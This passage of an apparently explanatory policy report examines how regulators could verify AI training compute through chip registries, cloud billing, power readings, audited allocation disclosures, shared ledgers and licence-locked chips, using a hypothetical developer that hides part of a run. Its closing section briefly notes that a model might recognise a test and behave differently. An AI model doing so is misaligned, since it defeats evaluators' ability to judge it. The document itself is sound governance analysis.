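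The keeper of the registry would also need to be independent of the developers, including Google, which designs its own chips. Scher and Thiergart mention monitoring the fabrication plants, which would give a count of the chips before any developer receives them.

Ansari rates cloud billing records "currently deployable" because cloud companies already record chip-hours to charge for them. But each company sees only its own customers' use. If A split the run equally among four cloud companies, each would bill for 27 million chip-hours, and someone would have to collect all four bills to see that the run had crossed the threshold.

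#### Inspectors, power meters and satellites

Scher and Thiergart say inspections could also start immediately, as long as inspectors could get into the buildings. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Baker and colleagues would borrow a practice from nuclear inspectors, who visit a facility during construction to check that it has no hidden rooms.

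A later version might let chips report their location. Several servers around the world would each send a chip a signed question, and the time it took to answer would limit how far it could be from each server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds comes from at most 200 kilometres away. But if A could extract the chip's private key, A could use it to answer from anywhere.

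Electricity use gives a much rougher count of chips. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws between 1.2 and 1.8 kilowatts. A site that draws 70 megawatts could then contain from 39,000 to 58,000 chips, which is far too wide a range to detect a 9% gap. But the readings would easily show that the site was as busy on day 70 as on day 30, when A claims to have returned the chips.

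Power companies may not have those readings, because more data centres are building their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) puts the planned gas capacity for this purpose at 177 gigawatts. The same study estimated Anthropic's total power use from its compute commitments. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a large developer's planned capacity this way, but they would not find an undisclosed cluster.

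Infrared satellite images can reveal the heat from a data centre, and taking them requires nobody's permission. Baker and colleagues still treat satellites as a supplement, because a determined builder could put the chips underground, under water or in a building disguised as something else. Hiding them would cost more and involve more contractors, any of whom might reveal the site.

Staff might also reveal a secret run. The published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A secret run would probably involve far fewer, and Baker and colleagues expect the number to fall as AI takes over more of the work.

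Of the six sources, only inspections always involve A directly, and a law could give inspectors a right of entry. Sales, billing and electricity records come from companies that A pays, so a regulator that wanted a chip count would do better to require these records by law than to rely on the companies to volunteer them.

The count doesn't have to be perfect to deter A. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a cheat has to escape every check to stay hidden. If five sources each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret run, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one would expose it.

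### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, proposed compute accounting for whole companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes a system in which companies regularly report how they used their compute and outside auditors check the reports. Lifland wants this mainly to slow AI development, but a training log could use the same method without that aim.

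Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the method in detail. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips did. Every record would give the chip type, the chip-hours and the time window, along with other details that depend on the work:

| Type of work | Other details in the record |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The owner, the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
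| Serving customers | The customer's access key, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the data goes into training |
| Internal use of models | The same details as for customers, and any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the number of tokens, and the work being monitored |

Records of model use would also include transcripts, unless an agreement prevented the company from keeping them.

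This would make A's cover story much harder to maintain. If A declared that its chips were serving customers from day 51 to day 90, it would have to account for 48 million chip-hours with access keys, token counts and, in most cases, transcripts. An auditor could check this with some of the customers.

The company would then convert the different chips into a common unit and sort the work by whether it improved the company's AI capabilities. It would also estimate how much compute was idle, which is 7% in Dean and Larsen's example. At that rate, A would have 7.6 million idle chip-hours, most of the 9.4 million that would take its declared run over the threshold. An auditor should therefore also ask for evidence of idle time, and power readings would be good evidence.

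When work is hard to classify, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss something that speeds up AI progress (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*). A similar rule for missing records in a training log could add any chip-hours that A can't document to A's most recent training run. The run's total would rise to 1.6 × 10^26 operations unless A could show what else the chips had been used for.

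Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Each disclosure would include the overall allocation, the method, the conversion rates between chips, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as improving capabilities, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked.

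Frequent publication would help a lot with A, because A couldn't wait until its run was over to choose a convenient length. It would have to file about three false reports during the run, while an auditor could still inspect the chips. If A also put a hash of its database into the joint log each time, it couldn't rewrite the records later without being detected.

#### The auditor's two tasks

According to Lifland, the auditor has to verify both that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using any other compute.

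Good access to A's systems would be enough for much of the first task. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 forerunner of these proposals, suggested giving auditors the same access as a privileged employee. But an auditor who spends every day in A's offices might never hear about a cluster that A rents through a subsidiary. Finding that cluster takes a chip count from outside the company. The August proposal also suggested that interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

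Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They argue that a stricter version with additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. In a blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

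Even if the estimate is right, it may not be precise enough for the largest developers. Suppose the error is 6% of a company's total compute. If A has only the 50,000 chips, that is 6.5 million chip-hours over 90 days, and a gap of 48 million would be obvious. If A has 500,000 chips, 6% is about 65 million, and the 48 million chip-hours from the missing 40 days would fit within the margin of error. A fixed limit in chip-hours would not give bigger companies more room to hide a run, but it would require much more accurate audits of them.

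### When two developers rent the same chips

A shared ledger does help with one part of compute accounting, which is checking developers' records against each other. Suppose A rents 50,000 chips from F for 90 days and is allowed to sublet them to B. A tells its auditor that B used the chips from day 51, while B tells its own auditor that A kept them throughout. Each account balances, but neither includes the 48 million chip-hours from days 51 to 90. If the auditors have promised to keep their clients' information confidential, they may never compare the two accounts.

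A shared ledger can prevent this by treating chip-hours like money in an account:

1. F and A sign an entry that assigns the 50,000 chips to A for 90 days.
2. The chip-hours remain in A's account until A and B both sign a transfer.
3. The software rejects any transfer of chip-hours that A has already transferred.
4. At the end of each fortnight, A has to account for every chip-hour still in its name.

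If B refuses to sign, A has to explain the 48 million chip-hours. Signing as a favour to A would only make B responsible for explaining them.

The validators' software can enforce this by checking the new entry against earlier ones, without any knowledge of the chips. Because the validators also agree on the order of entries, if A signs over the same chip-hours to both B and C, they accept whichever transfer comes first and reject the other. If each developer kept a separate log, readers would find the duplicate only after both transfers had gone through. A trusted registrar with an ordinary database could also prevent duplicate transfers, if the developers were willing to accept one.

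The ledger still depends on its first entry, the record of the lease. If F and A never make that entry, no account will show the lease's chip-hours as missing.

Developers already rent chips from one another on a very large scale. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, the company has two agreements with SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Even at $6 per chip-hour, three times the price assumed for A, that would buy more than 500 million chip-hours a month, or nearly five times A's whole run. Anthropic also has long-term commitments with Google, another competitor. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period, so a ledger would have to track changes in who is using the chips.

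### Chips that need permission to run

The approaches so far look for missing entries after the chips have started work. A more drastic approach is to build chips that won't run properly without an entry. Under offline licensing, a chip slows itself down unless it regularly receives a licence signed with a key it recognises. With multi-party approval, several organisations have to sign each licence.

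If A's chips worked this way, its run would look quite different:

1. A requests a licence for 50,000 chips for 50 days.
2. The required organisations sign it, and the licence becomes an entry in the log.
3. The chips check the signatures and run at full speed.
4. After day 50 the licence expires and the chips slow down. To train for another 40 days, A needs a second licence for 48 million chip-hours.

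A could no longer train for 90 days and record only 50. But it might still request a licence for inference and use the chips for training, so the signers would need evidence of what the chips had done under the previous licence. Baker and colleagues suggest using signed records from the chips as evidence.

The log would then be complete for every chip with a working lock. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If the leading chipmakers began now, that would happen between 2032 and 2034. Older chips would still run without a licence, and A would have years to look for a way around the lock on the new ones.

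A legislature could act much sooner, without special hardware, by requiring approval before a run. But a company that ignored the rule would train on chips that nobody was watching. Lifland argues that such a rule therefore depends, like the disclosures, on checking the visible compute and ruling out hidden compute.

#### If the developers sign the licences

If the seven validators also sign the licences, with the same quorum of five, the six from A to F can approve any run without G. Each will want its own licences approved quickly, and they may well sign one another's requests without asking many questions.

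Any three validators can also block a licence by refusing to sign. A developer can keep training while an ordinary log entry is delayed, but a delayed licence leaves 50,000 rented chips idle at a cost of $2.4 million a day. B, C and D could hold up A's next model this way until they had released their own. A newcomer without a validator seat would be in an even weaker position, and would have good grounds to complain of a boycott.

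If five of the seven validators were outsiders, the two developers could neither approve a run alone nor block one, which would solve both problems. Giving the only key to a government would be simpler, but the government could stop a company's work for political reasons. For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions.

They also describe a milder version that might suit a training log better. A would own a few special chips that granted licences to all its others, and an outsider would monitor everything that went in or out of those few. A could start any run without rivals or regulators holding it up, but the outsider would know about it. A would keep spare licensing chips in a secure place in case somebody sabotaged the originals. The outsider should not be a competitor, because the timing and size of the licences would reveal A's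 plans.

### Releases are easier to see than training runs

An outsider can find a missing entry for a public release without counting chips. Anyone can look at A's list of available models, try one and check whether it is in the log. If every release entry also has to name the training run that produced the model, a public model with no training entry will point investigators to an unlogged run. Cloud companies could enforce the logging rule by refusing unlogged models, much as browsers refuse unlogged certificates.

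Baker and colleagues give three reasons why checking public products isn't enough. A developer might recognise a test and make its model behave differently. A model's behaviour also reveals little about its training. And many uses of a model are not public, including cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and a company's own research.

If A kept its new model for internal use, investigators would have no product to test and no release entry to look for. They would have to start from the chips, the electricity and the people who worked on the run.
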